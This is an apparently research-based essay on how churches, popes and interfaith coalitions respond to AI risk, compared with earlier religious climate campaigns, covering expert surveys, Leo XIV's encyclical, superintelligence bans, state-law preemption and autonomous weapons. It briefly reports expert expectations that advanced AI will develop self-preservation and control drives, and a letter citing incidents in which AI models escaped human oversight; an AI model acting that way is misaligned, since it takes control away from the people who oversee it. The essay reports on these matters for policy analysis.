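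In September 2026, after AI company leaders had called for a slowdown, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* asked several British Christians how seriously to take predictions of extinction. The newspaper doesn't introduce any of them as an AI researcher:

| Speaker | Background | View of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Merrifield | Heads Christians in Science | Suspects the companies' motives, but thinks AI endangers much |
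| John Wyatt | Research scientist, AI Christian Partnership | Finds extinction "overblown", but expects AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems |
| David Watts | Biophysicist and materials scientist | Calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth |
| David Wilkinson | Astrophysicist and minister | Sees hype on both sides and advises caution |
| Mike Jackson | Baptist minister, "AI ethics translator" | Compares AI to Babel, but finds hope in God's plans |

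Watts argued that robots need electricity and humans don't, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably destroy each other. Neither point is very reassuring, because modern cities need electricity for clean water and hospitals, and people would be living in the middle of any war between the machines. His knowledge of materials doesn't make him an authority on this question, but many readers will trust him because he is a Christian professor.

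Telling churches to listen to Christian scientists can backfire on campaigners, because some of those scientists will tell churches to worry less about AI. Climate campaigners faced the same problem with the Cornwall Alliance, which had its own scientists, but they could answer that nearly all climate scientists disagreed with the Alliance.

### What the experts agree on

Houghton could tell evangelicals that he was passing on the view of his whole profession. Each IPCC report found more evidence than the last that humans were warming the planet. In his interview with Henderson, he could also cite a joint statement by the national science academies of the G8 countries, China, India and Brazil.

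A Christian AI researcher can't make the same claim about extinction. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median among the 1,321 who answered this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). The mean is so far above the median that some respondents must have given much higher numbers than most.

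Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about the reasons behind such numbers. He found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool humans can control and another that sees future AI as an agent they may not be able to control. Of all the experts, 51% thought that sufficiently advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

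The experts agreed more about whether to take the danger seriously. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think a danger gets too much publicity and still want competent people to work on it.

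Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves. Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about the reasons to worry. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part. In the survey, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, but fewer would probably say so now.

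A speaker can therefore tell a church that most experts in Field's survey thought the risk deserved concern, but she shouldn't say that most experts expect a catastrophe. The first claim is accurate, but it leaves room for debate among experts, and Peter Illyn said that such debate lets busy pastors avoid the subject of climate change. More research may not settle the debate about AI in time, because researchers are estimating the chance of something that has never happened, whereas climate scientists came to agree about warming they could measure.

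### A book talk at Harvard

The closest AI equivalent to the lecture studies is a survey from a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

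Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. The talk influenced newcomers most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

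These numbers are a poor guide to how a church would respond, because people who go out on a Wednesday evening to hear about a book with that title are already interested. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. The survey didn't ask about religion.

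Like the lecture studies, the Harvard survey had no comparison group, since every participant heard the talk. Kestin and Soares, who reported the results, also had a stake in them, since Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator. They didn't survey the audience again, so their evidence on persistence is weaker than the month of follow-up at Dallas Baptist. But their audience heard objections during the event, which answers part of Beisner's complaint about one-sided lectures.

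The result about newcomers is probably the most useful for churches, though it comes from only 15 people. Many churchgoers have heard little about the risk of losing control of AI, so there may be more room to change their minds than there was at Harvard. Researchers could test whether a speaker's faith helps by showing the same recorded talk on AI at several Christian colleges and telling only half of the students that the speaker is a Christian. Showing it at a secular college too could test Doug Hayhoe's guess about the host.

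## Papal teaching on climate and on AI

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical on the environment, in June 2015. It got a lot of publicity, but most American bishops never mentioned climate change in their columns for local Catholics, and the letter seems to have had more influence on people already inclined to agree with it than on others. In May 2026, Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. He gives Catholics good reasons to oppose the race to build more powerful AI, but he doesn't discuss the danger that people could lose control of it, so campaigners worried about that danger can quote him for only part of their case.

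### How an encyclical reaches Catholics

Popes used to address encyclicals mainly to bishops, who were expected to teach them to everyone else. In theory, a bishop still explains the letter to his priests and writes about it for his diocese (the area he runs), the priests preach on it, and parishioners remember it when they vote or discuss the issue with their families. Modern popes also write for people outside the Church. Francis addressed *Laudato Si'* to every person on the planet, and people whose bishop ignored it could still hear about it in the news.

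Catholics owe a pope's moral teaching serious respect, but they don't have to agree with him about climate science. Francis wrote that the church doesn't presume to settle scientific questions. He relied on scientists for the claim that humans are warming the planet, and used his authority to teach that people have a duty to respond, above all because warming hurts the poor. A Catholic who rejected the science could therefore set aside the duty without feeling disobedient.

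Some prominent Republican Catholics quickly objected to Pope Francis's teaching on climate. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) quotes Jeb Bush, then running for president, as saying he didn't get his economic policy from his pope. The former senator Rick Santorum recommended "leaving science to scientists", though Francis had largely deferred to them. Conservative commentators went further, and some, including the radio host Rush Limbaugh, called the pope's criticism of capitalism Marxist.

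The church had addressed the environment before Francis, so none of this was because the subject was new. Paul VI listed damage to the environment among the world's social problems in 1971, and the US bishops' conference issued a statement on climate change in 2001 that also stressed the danger to the poor.

### What the bishops passed on

The sociologist Sabrina Danielsen, the theologian Daniel DiLeo and their student Emily Burke studied how much of the pope's message on climate change American bishops repeated. They examined 12,077 columns that 201 bishops wrote for their dioceses, from a year before *Laudato Si'* to four years after it. According to Newswise's *U.S. bishops silent on moral issue of climate change, new study finds*, 74% of the bishops never mentioned climate change. Only 56 columns described it as real or already happening, and 29 called it urgent.

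Inside Climate News' *Catholic Bishops in the US Largely Ignore the Pope’s Concern* reports that 93 columns, about one in 130, mentioned climate change. A Catholic who read one column a week would have come across the subject roughly once every two and a half years.

The three researchers reported in *Most U.S. Catholic bishops kept silent on Francis' climate change push* (Religion News Service, 2021) that just nine of the 93 columns named a particular climate policy, such as the Paris Agreement. The bishops did write about the politics of abortion, so they weren't avoiding politics in general. Francis mentioned climate change 24 times in the letter and abortion once, but the bishops mentioned the two equally often when they discussed the letter.

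DiLeo told Inside Climate News that the results made him frustrated, sad and angry, because bishops are supposed to teach the whole faith. He and his colleagues suspect that the bishops' own conservatism explains much of the result, but they admit that their data don't prove this. Some bishops may have felt they knew too little about climate change, or thought the subject belonged to the national conference, which had campaigned for the mercury rule in 2011. A bishop could also have preached about climate change without writing a column on it.

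Not many Catholics seem to have heard such preaching, though. In a poll taken about a month after the letter came out, 40% of Catholics knew of the pope's efforts on global warming (NORC, *New Survey On Americans’ Views On Papal Encyclical On Climate Change*, 2015). Only 23% of those Catholics had heard about the letter at Mass, according to Li and colleagues, so about one Catholic in eleven had heard of it there. Most Americans in the poll thought it was appropriate for the pope to take a public position on warming, but very few saw it as a matter of religion, social justice or poverty, which was how Francis had presented it.

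The press did better, and by October 56% of Catholics had learned of the pope's views from the media, according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming* (2015). But newspapers and radio shows usually include the pope's critics, whom a parish priest could leave out.

### The Francis effect

George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015) makes the most optimistic claim for the encyclical, that the pope's teaching helped make Americans, and especially Catholics, more concerned about global warming. Researchers at George Mason and Yale surveyed the same people in the spring of 2015 and again in early October, after the encyclical's release and the pope's September visit to the United States.

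The sample was 905 people, 222 of them Catholics, according to Commonweal. The share who were worried about warming rose by 8 points among all Americans and 11 points among Catholics, as Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* reported. The National Catholic Reporter gives larger gains on the question of who would suffer:

| People whom warming could harm | Americans who recognized this in October | Catholics who recognized this in October |
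|---|---|---|
| People in developing countries | 63% (up 15 points) | 62% (up 17 points) |
| The world's poor | 61% (up 12 points) | 62% (up 20 points) |
| Future generations | 50% (up 11 points) | 51% (up 13 points) |

The biggest gain was among Catholics on harm to the poor, Francis's main theme, which suggests his influence. But Catholics were only about a quarter of the sample, so everyone else must have gained roughly 9 points on the same question. Either the pope persuaded many non-Catholics, or something else was raising concern that summer. In August, President Obama announced limits on carbon emissions from power plants, and governments were preparing for the Paris climate summit. The survey can't separate these causes because it had no group that missed the pope's message but lived through everything else.

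The researchers also asked Catholics whether the pope had influenced their views, and 35% said he had. Religion News Service breaks that figure down into 6% who said he had influenced them a lot, 6% who said some and 23% who said a little. People are not very good at knowing what changed their minds, but these answers suggest that the pope's influence was mostly slight.

### People who had heard of the letter

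Li and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They interviewed 2,755 Americans by telephone, half in the week before the encyclical's release on June 18 and half in the two weeks after, and included extra Catholics so that they could study Catholics separately. Of those interviewed, 16% had heard about the encyclical before the release and 29% after it. The researchers compared people who had heard about it with those who hadn't, accounting for factors including age, education, race and use of liberal and conservative news media.

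Overall, people who had heard of the letter were no more concerned about climate change than people who hadn't. But among liberals, those who knew about it were more concerned than those who didn't, while among conservatives they were less concerned. The researchers found the same split when they asked whether climate change would hurt the poor more than the better off. Conservatives who had heard of the letter were less likely to think so, even though it discussed the poor.

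Catholics split along the same political lines as everyone else. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical rated Francis as less credible on climate change than those who hadn't. When the pope disagreed with their political allies, they seem to have trusted him less on the subject instead of changing their own views.

Li and colleagues' own follow-up casts doubt on their claim that the pope's message "backfired" with conservatives. People who had heard about a papal letter on climate change in June 2015 probably followed politics closely, and such people tend to have stronger views to begin with, so the letter may not have polarized anyone. To check, the researchers looked at 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the letter's release. The 175 who heard about it between interviews did not become significantly more polarized about climate change. The change in the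 pope's credibility did appear again, although conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to lower their rating of him.

A modest effect could go undetected in a group of 175, and even in the full sample the differences were small. The safest reading is that the encyclical didn't win over conservatives in its first two weeks, though it's unclear whether it drove them further away.

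Asheley Landrum, then a researcher at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, led a later study. She found that the pope's message did not directly change people's climate beliefs. It did make some people, mostly liberals, think he was more credible on climate change, and those people then agreed with him more.

### Why the studies disagree

An experiment with 1,212 American adults gave an even more hopeful result. The researchers briefly exposed some participants to Pope Francis before asking about climate change. Those participants were more likely to call it a moral issue, and the effect was especially strong among Republicans. They also felt more personally responsible for contributing to the problem. Because the researchers chose these participants at random, differences in people's news habits can't explain the result.

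The experiment and the surveys measured different things. A Republican can decide that climate change is a moral issue without becoming any surer that humans cause it. Li and colleagues combined answers to three questions into one score: how serious climate change is, whether humans cause it and what most scientists believe. The last two are about science, and Republican politicians had just said publicly that the pope had no special knowledge of it. In the George Mason surveys too, the share of Americans who thought warming was happening rose only 4 points, much less than the share who thought it would hurt the poor.

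The timing also differed. In June, news about the letter focused largely on a quarrel between the pope and American conservatives. In September, Francis visited the United States and was greeted by friendly crowds. Li and colleagues suggest that people may have become more receptive as the coverage became less contentious, which would explain why the October survey found gains that theirs didn't. The experiment presented the pope to participants without any mention of the quarrel.

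So the results are compatible. Francis probably helped some people see climate change as a moral question and think more about the poor, at least for a few months. He changed fewer minds about the science. Any effect on white Catholics doesn't seem to have set them apart in the long run. In PRRI's 2023 survey, eight years after the encyclical, they were slightly less likely than Americans as a whole to think that humans were the main cause of climate change.

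### What Leo XIV wrote about AI

Leo XIV timed his letter to the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII responded to the factories and slums of the industrial revolution by defending fair wages and workers' right to organize. Catholics regard it as the start of the church's modern social teaching, and it gave the labor movement moral support. In a commentary on Leo XIV's letter, the Jesuit priest Antonio Spadaro writes that Leo XIV is doing for the human person in the age of algorithms what Leo XIII did for wages.

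Leo also borrows from *Laudato Si'*, in which Francis criticized the "technocratic paradigm", a habit of deciding everything by efficiency, control and profit. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* describes Leo's letter as an attempt to use all of Catholic social teaching against that habit, with AI as the main example. The letter is nearly 43,000 words long and takes about three hours to read. Few parishioners will read it all, so most will know only what a priest or a journalist tells them.

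Leo objects that a few private companies are making decisions about AI for everyone. He criticizes the "race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets", which he thinks companies and governments are running for commercial or geopolitical dominance. He wants a shared framework, including at the international level, to restrain this race. The bishops' conference summed up his message as a call to "disarm" AI. The word fits because Leo treats competition between companies and between armies as parts of one problem. He also discusses autonomous weapons and gives advice about mass surveillance.

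On work, Leo warns about job losses and recommends retraining and new forms of taxation, in line with the older Catholic teaching that labor has worth beyond the wage. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues that this is much too timid. Retraining helps when a factory closes, but it won't help much if AI companies automate most jobs, because there may be little left to retrain for. Haggstrom makes almost the opposite complaint in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, that Leo never seriously asks whether society should stay organized around paid work once machines can do it.

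Leo wants the wealth that AI creates to spread around the world and benefit the poor, though Transformer notes that he gives no specifics. He also discusses data sovereignty, the idea that a people should control the data it produces. This fits the complaint that poor countries have no say in how companies build AI.

### Loss of control in Vatican documents

Transformer mainly criticizes Leo for never discussing artificial general intelligence or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. Haggstrom considers the silence about extinction a worse flaw than any in the passages on work. He would forgive the flaws in those passages for the sake of an alliance against reckless AI companies.

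Leo mostly writes about AI as something people use, for good or ill. He argues that AI isn't a person, because it has no body and doesn't grow inwardly through experience. If AI is a tool, the worry is about the people who use it, so it makes sense to write about executives and generals. In Field's survey of AI experts, one of the two camps also saw AI as a tool that humans can control. But whether AI is a person has little to do with whether people can control it. Laboratories have to contain viruses, for example, even though viruses have no inner life either.

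One reader who commented on Transformer's article defended Pope Leo, arguing that nobody knows whether AI will keep improving at its present rate and that warnings many people find exaggerated could do more harm than good. This argument has some merit. Francis could cite a scientific consensus on warming and still failed to persuade conservatives, while Leo would have had to pick a side among experts who disagree. But Leo could have reported the disagreement and said what people should do while it lasts.

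Other Vatican texts address AI risk more directly. In January 2025, two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Francis had commissioned. It is mostly about the difference between what a machine does and what a mind does. *Transformer* credits it with discussing both artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk. The discussion of catastrophic risk is in the section on war, which reports some researchers' fear that autonomous weapons could one day threaten humanity's survival.

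The International Theological Commission, a group of scholars who advise the Vatican, was more direct in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* It warned that artificial general intelligence could have consequences that "risk escaping human control", according to Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*. But the warning was conditional on people deliberately weakening or giving up parts of their own intelligence. That scenario is closer to a gradual loss of control than to a system escaping from a laboratory.

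Paolo Benanti, the friar who advises the Vatican on AI, wrote in Transformer that the development of superintelligence "cannot be permitted to proceed without sufficient oversight." Catholic campaigners can therefore cite statements on loss of control, but these come from an adviser, a commission and a note. All three carry less authority than an encyclical, and far fewer Catholics will have heard of them.

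A campaigner can still use the encyclical honestly. An international agreement to slow the AI race would reduce the danger of losing control of AI, whether or not its supporters had that danger in mind. But she can't tell a parish that the pope has warned about extinction.

### The launch and the first reactions

Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a German climate scientist, spoke at the Vatican's presentation of *Laudato Si'* in 2015. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*. Olah is also a scientist, known for studying what goes on inside neural networks, but his company is in the AI race that Leo criticizes. According to Transformer, he spoke more clearly than the pope did about the need to redistribute wealth worldwide if AI takes people's jobs.

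His presence is easy to attack. Another reader of Transformer's article commented that the head of an AI company would much rather get a lecture about water use than a demand for independent tests before every release. That suspicion is fair in general but doesn't fit Anthropic well, since its chief executive asked the government for mandatory risk assessments six months later. The evangelical climate campaign was open to similar attacks once its critics discovered which foundations were funding it. A pope is less vulnerable than the EEN was, since nobody thinks he needs Anthropic's money, but Catholics who distrust AI companies may still wonder why one was represented on the platform.

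The early Catholic reactions to Leo's letter were friendlier than those of 2015 in that they seemed to accept the facts, at least about present AI. Many conservative critics of *Laudato Si'* had disputed the facts before they got to the theology. The conservative journal First Things asked in its headline whether Leo's letter was a missed opportunity, yet it called AI a "frightening" juggernaut and assumed everyone could agree that AI was accelerating with few restraints.

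Robert Barron, a Minnesota bishop with a large online following, praised what Leo wrote about AI, but in *Pope Leo sees AI age clearly* he also worried that people would remember the letter only as "the AI encyclical", just as they remember *Laudato Si'* as the one about global warming. His worry is reasonable, since both popes wrote about much more than those subjects. American bishops, however, did not overemphasize global warming in *Laudato Si'*. If they all follow Barron's advice and focus on the wider themes, their parishioners may hear little about AI.

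Leo has the help of a network that didn't exist when Francis published his letter. The Laudato Si' Action Platform, which grew out of that letter and serves Catholics who want to act on it, passed on a summary of *Magnifica Humanitas* the day it came out (*Presentation of Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). The people on its mailing list are good recruits because they already read encyclicals and act on them, but for the same reason their response is poor evidence of what other Catholics will do.

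### What to expect from American Catholics

Nobody seems to have published a study of Catholic opinion before and after Leo's letter or a count of bishops' columns on AI, so the record of *Laudato Si'* is the best guide available.

It suggests that most Catholics won't hear about the letter at Mass. Bishops may find AI easier to write about than climate change, because parents and workers in their dioceses are already asking about it and it doesn't yet divide Catholics as much by party. But a bishop who felt unqualified to explain climate change is unlikely to feel confident explaining neural networks. Someone could check this within a couple of years by repeating Danielsen and her colleagues' count.

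It also suggests that a pope can more easily make people see an issue as a moral one than change what they believe about the facts. This helps with present harms, because people already accept that chatbots exist and that companies are racing to build more powerful AI. Leo only has to persuade Catholics that they have a duty to act. Loss of control is harder because churchgoers also have to believe that people might be unable to stop an advanced system, and papal authority was weakest on this kind of factual question in 2015. Even a pope who wrote at length about superintelligence might persuade mainly those who already feared it.

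A survey now would be hard to interpret, since the heads of AI companies publicly called for a slowdown in September, four months after the encyclical. If Catholics have become more worried since the spring, those statements may be as responsible as the pope's. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment in which they show some Catholics a short passage from Leo on the AI race and show others the same passage without his name. They could then ask both groups separately whether the race is a moral issue and whether people could lose control of AI. If the results match those of the climate studies, Leo's name will make Catholics more likely to see the race as a moral issue but have little effect on whether they think people could lose control.

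## Religious coalitions on AI and who organises them

Religious leaders in the United States signed at least six joint appeals on AI between May 2025 and April 2026. Some called for a ban on superintelligence, and others for protecting state AI laws or requiring a human decision before a machine kills anyone. Many leaders signed more than one appeal. Their only clear success so far has been on state laws, where they had a lot of help. Secular groups that worry about loss of control launched, publicized or paid for much of this work, which exposes it to the kind of attack the ECI faced over its foundation money.

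### Two appeals about superintelligence

On May 21, 2025, two evangelical ministers with ties to Donald Trump sent him an open letter about AI. Perrigo describes those ties in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Samuel Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Johnnie Moore, who founded a public relations firm, served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign.

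The Future of Life Institute is a secular nonprofit that campaigns against the danger of human extinction from AI. Its *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a modest request for an advisory council, with believers and ethicists involved, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. The paper opposes building smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. But it also says that the AI revolution shouldn't slow down and that America has to win the race: "There is no alternative. We must win." If the race is toward superintelligence, these last two positions conflict with the paper's opposition to uncontrollable machines, because a country that refuses to lose has to keep going for as long as its rival does.

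Eighteen pastors and other leaders had signed the letter when it came out, according to Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill providing protections to victims*. The list later grew to more than 30 names, including Doug Clay, the head of the Assemblies of God, and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father". The letter doesn't seem to have influenced the White House, since Trump signed an order against state AI laws seven months later.

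In October 2025 FLI launched a much blunter appeal, for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names some of the hundreds of signers, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry. The religious supporters included Moore, NAE president Walter Kim and papal adviser Paolo Benanti.

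Moore now called superintelligent machines unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". This is consistent with his letter to Trump only if the race he said America must win is a race for useful tools, which seems to be his view. Kim was milder, warning that a rush to superintelligence without moral limits could spoil AI's potential to relieve suffering.

Campaigners on loss of control should value Kim's signature most, since the NAE spent years avoiding a position on climate change. But Hardin's announcement calls him an evangelical leader and doesn't mention the NAE. Leith Anderson also signed the ECI in his own name, and it never bound his members.

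A year later, both chambers of Congress had a bill called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a citizens' petition from October 2026, says the bill would pause the most advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and would prohibit systems that exceed human capabilities or that humans can't control. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3. It resembles FLI's statement, but nothing connects it to the religious signers in particular. By then, the heads of AI companies were also asking for limits.

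### The Rome statement

On October 23, 2025, the American Security Foundation brought Jewish and Christian leaders to Rome to sign a joint statement on AI ethics. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists Kim and Moore among the signers, along with Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition, Rabbi David Bashevkin, and Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos.

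The signers set out five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, human dignity, and the common good. Hardly anyone in the AI industry would publicly object to these. The signers also make a stricter demand, that nobody develop superintelligence until people agree it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". FLI's appeal set nearly the same conditions in the same month and defined superintelligence in almost the same words, so one text probably drew on the other.

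Torjesen gave reasons that a creation care campaigner would recognize: the commands to love one's neighbor and protect "the least of these", and Genesis 2:15, the verse about looking after the Garden of Eden. Kim explained his reasons in a Wall Street Journal article the following July. *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026) begins with the good that AI could do and argues that the moral purpose to direct it "won't emerge spontaneously", so believers have to help supply it. Its message is more hopeful than FLI's and probably easier to give to a congregation that already uses chatbots.

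The statement had no enforcement mechanism. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that AI companies have since asked clergy for moral advice. But asking for advice doesn't commit a company to the red line.

### The fight over state laws

In the spring of 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a moratorium on state regulation of AI, and its supporters tied it to federal broadband money. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. On June 23 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose the moratorium. The letter's 14 signers included Kim, Salguero, an imam at Duke University and the two directors of Mormon Women for Ethical Government.

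They defended state laws on democratic grounds, arguing that people close to a community know its needs and that states often try out policies the country later adopts. They also argued that a ban on state laws would leave the largest technology companies to govern AI themselves. They called the broadband condition coercion. They wanted rules to protect children, workers and people whose images end up in fake pornography. They called AI "a tool to be stewarded wisely" and did not mention extinction or loss of control.

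On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. In November, House Republicans considered putting a similar measure into the annual defense bill, which Congress always has to pass. Trump asked for "one Federal Standard", and a draft executive order to challenge state laws in court was circulating, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

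The faith leaders wrote again on November 24, reusing most of the June letter. They now called themselves the Word & Wisdom coalition, which is roughly the old Greek name in English. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, counts 43 of them. All but one of the June signers returned, and 19 rabbis joined, according to the list that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published. So did Mat Staver of Liberty Counsel, a conservative Christian legal group, and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies. Evangelicals were prominent on the list but probably a minority, and it didn't include any Catholic bishops. (A group of bishops had sent Congress their own recommendations on AI in June.)

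Toscano, who is Catholic, also runs the Faith Family Technology network with Brad Littlejohn, which holds a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders of many faiths. Chow reports that its members wrote and circulated letters against preemption and were in private contact with the team behind *War Room*, Bannon's podcast and a major right-wing opponent of the moratorium. They also worked on Josh Hawley's chatbot bill. The ECI bought advertisements and waited for famous names to influence Congress, while Toscano's network talks to the few people writing or attacking a bill.

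Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the defense bill, but Trump issued an order on his own in December. It told federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state laws, for example by withholding money or going to court, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025).

The argument continued in January 2026, when a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group, asked Congress to preempt state laws temporarily. It argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a careful national framework, while existing laws still applied. The faith leaders also wanted a federal framework, but they disagreed with the coalition about whether states should have to wait for it and whether states could go beyond it afterwards.

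### How much credit the religious groups deserve

The religious groups that opposed the moratorium were small, so they cannot have produced the 99–1 vote against it on their own. In a letter listing the moratorium's opponents, Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman, pointed out that 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had also come out against it before the vote. Senators had an obvious reason to listen to the attorneys general, who enforce the laws that Congress was proposing to block.

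The outcome was also settled before the vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed to a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate. She backed out the night before the vote, saying that the language could let technology companies go on exploiting children and others. Even Cruz then voted to remove the moratorium. If religious groups made a difference, they probably did so earlier, by making Republicans like Blackburn uneasy about voting against child safety. The network's contact with Bannon's team could also have helped. Neither effect is documented, and the network has an interest in overstating its influence.

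Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a secular AI safety group, told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" on members of Congress, especially on the right, who are guided by their faith. He was talking about allies whose letter he had publicized, but the claim is reasonable, since a Republican who ignores an AI safety group might still take a call from the NAE.

The clergy can claim less credit for the November fight. In the same week as their letter, 280 state lawmakers from 43 states, including 103 Republicans, sent one of their own, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. When FLI told its readers about the victory, it credited a public backlash, "particularly among conservative state lawmakers", and didn't mention religious leaders, although it was about to offer them grants.

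So the religious coalition was one member of a large, mostly secular alliance. It also had the easier job of defending existing powers, as supporters of the mercury rule did in 2012.

The result matters for loss of control, even though the letters weren't about it. States kept their power to regulate advanced AI as well as chatbots, and in December New York used it to enact a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to describe how they handle safety and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The faith leaders hadn't asked for that law, but it would have been much harder to defend if Congress had passed the moratorium. This is probably the best example so far of people who are concerned about present harms helping to address loss of control without having to believe in that danger.

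By September 2026 part of the alliance was more explicit. Toscano's institute, a think tank that works on families, joined several AI safety groups in a letter to the Senate. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, was mainly about loss of control. The signatories told senators that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight. They wanted binding federal standards and independent audits, with states free to go further. The institute's signature doesn't show what the churches in Toscano's network think.

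### The appeal on weapons

In April 2026, 20 people who described themselves as "shepherds of our communities" asked the armed services committees to restrict autonomous weapons. They wanted a law requiring a person to examine each target an AI system recommends, check that striking it would be lawful, and then approve the strike. They accepted exceptions for emergencies and for missile defense, where waiting for approval could be fatal.

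They considered the Defense Department's call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague, and objected that the secretary of defense can change the policy without asking Congress. They also argued that a machine can't grasp what it means to kill somebody's parent or child.

The 20 signers of the text published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) include six rabbis and one Catholic monsignor, and most of the others run organizations or teach. Twelve had also signed the November letter on state laws. Neither the National Association of Evangelicals nor any large denomination signed, which is a serious gap for a message aimed partly at Republican committee chairmen.

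Religious and political leaders later took positions close to the signers', though. In May, Leo XIV wrote in *Magnifica Humanitas* that decisions to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated processes". Human Rights Watch welcomed that line in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said something similar in a speech at the Air Force Academy. On July 17, two Democrats and a Republican introduced a bill on human control of autonomous weapons. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. The bill would stop a secretary of defense from dropping the rule, but it keeps the phrase the signers had called vague.

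The 20 signers probably deserve little credit for this. Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* cites a poll that had already found 75% of Americans in favor of meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, and Vance has far more influence over Republicans than the signers do.

The weapons rule is closer to the problem of losing control of AI than age checks are, since it keeps a person in charge of something dangerous. But it covers commanders who choose to hand a decision to AI, and would do little about a system that does not follow their orders. *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* (Letman, 2026) describes some religious groups renewing their calls for nuclear disarmament because of AI.

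### Courses for congregations

The ECI's organizers never built a base in local churches. Two newer projects are trying to start there, or at least with pastors.

Religious Voices and Responsible AI is a joint project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and AI and Faith, a group of technologists and scholars. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded it. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (IST, 2025) announced the project in October. The partners planned to pilot courses in nondenominational evangelical churches in Southern California and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. These areas have many believers and many technology companies.

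Each finished course has five units, and each unit of the Christian course takes one to two hours. Groups learn how AI works, discuss it through Scripture, and decide in the last unit how they want to respond. *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, a website by AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology, lists two churches and a Christian collective in Pasadena and a church in San Jose among the pilot sites. Organizers used feedback from the sites to recommend how long sessions should last. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who took the course changed their minds about AI or wrote to a legislator, though a few questions before and after would have been easy to add.

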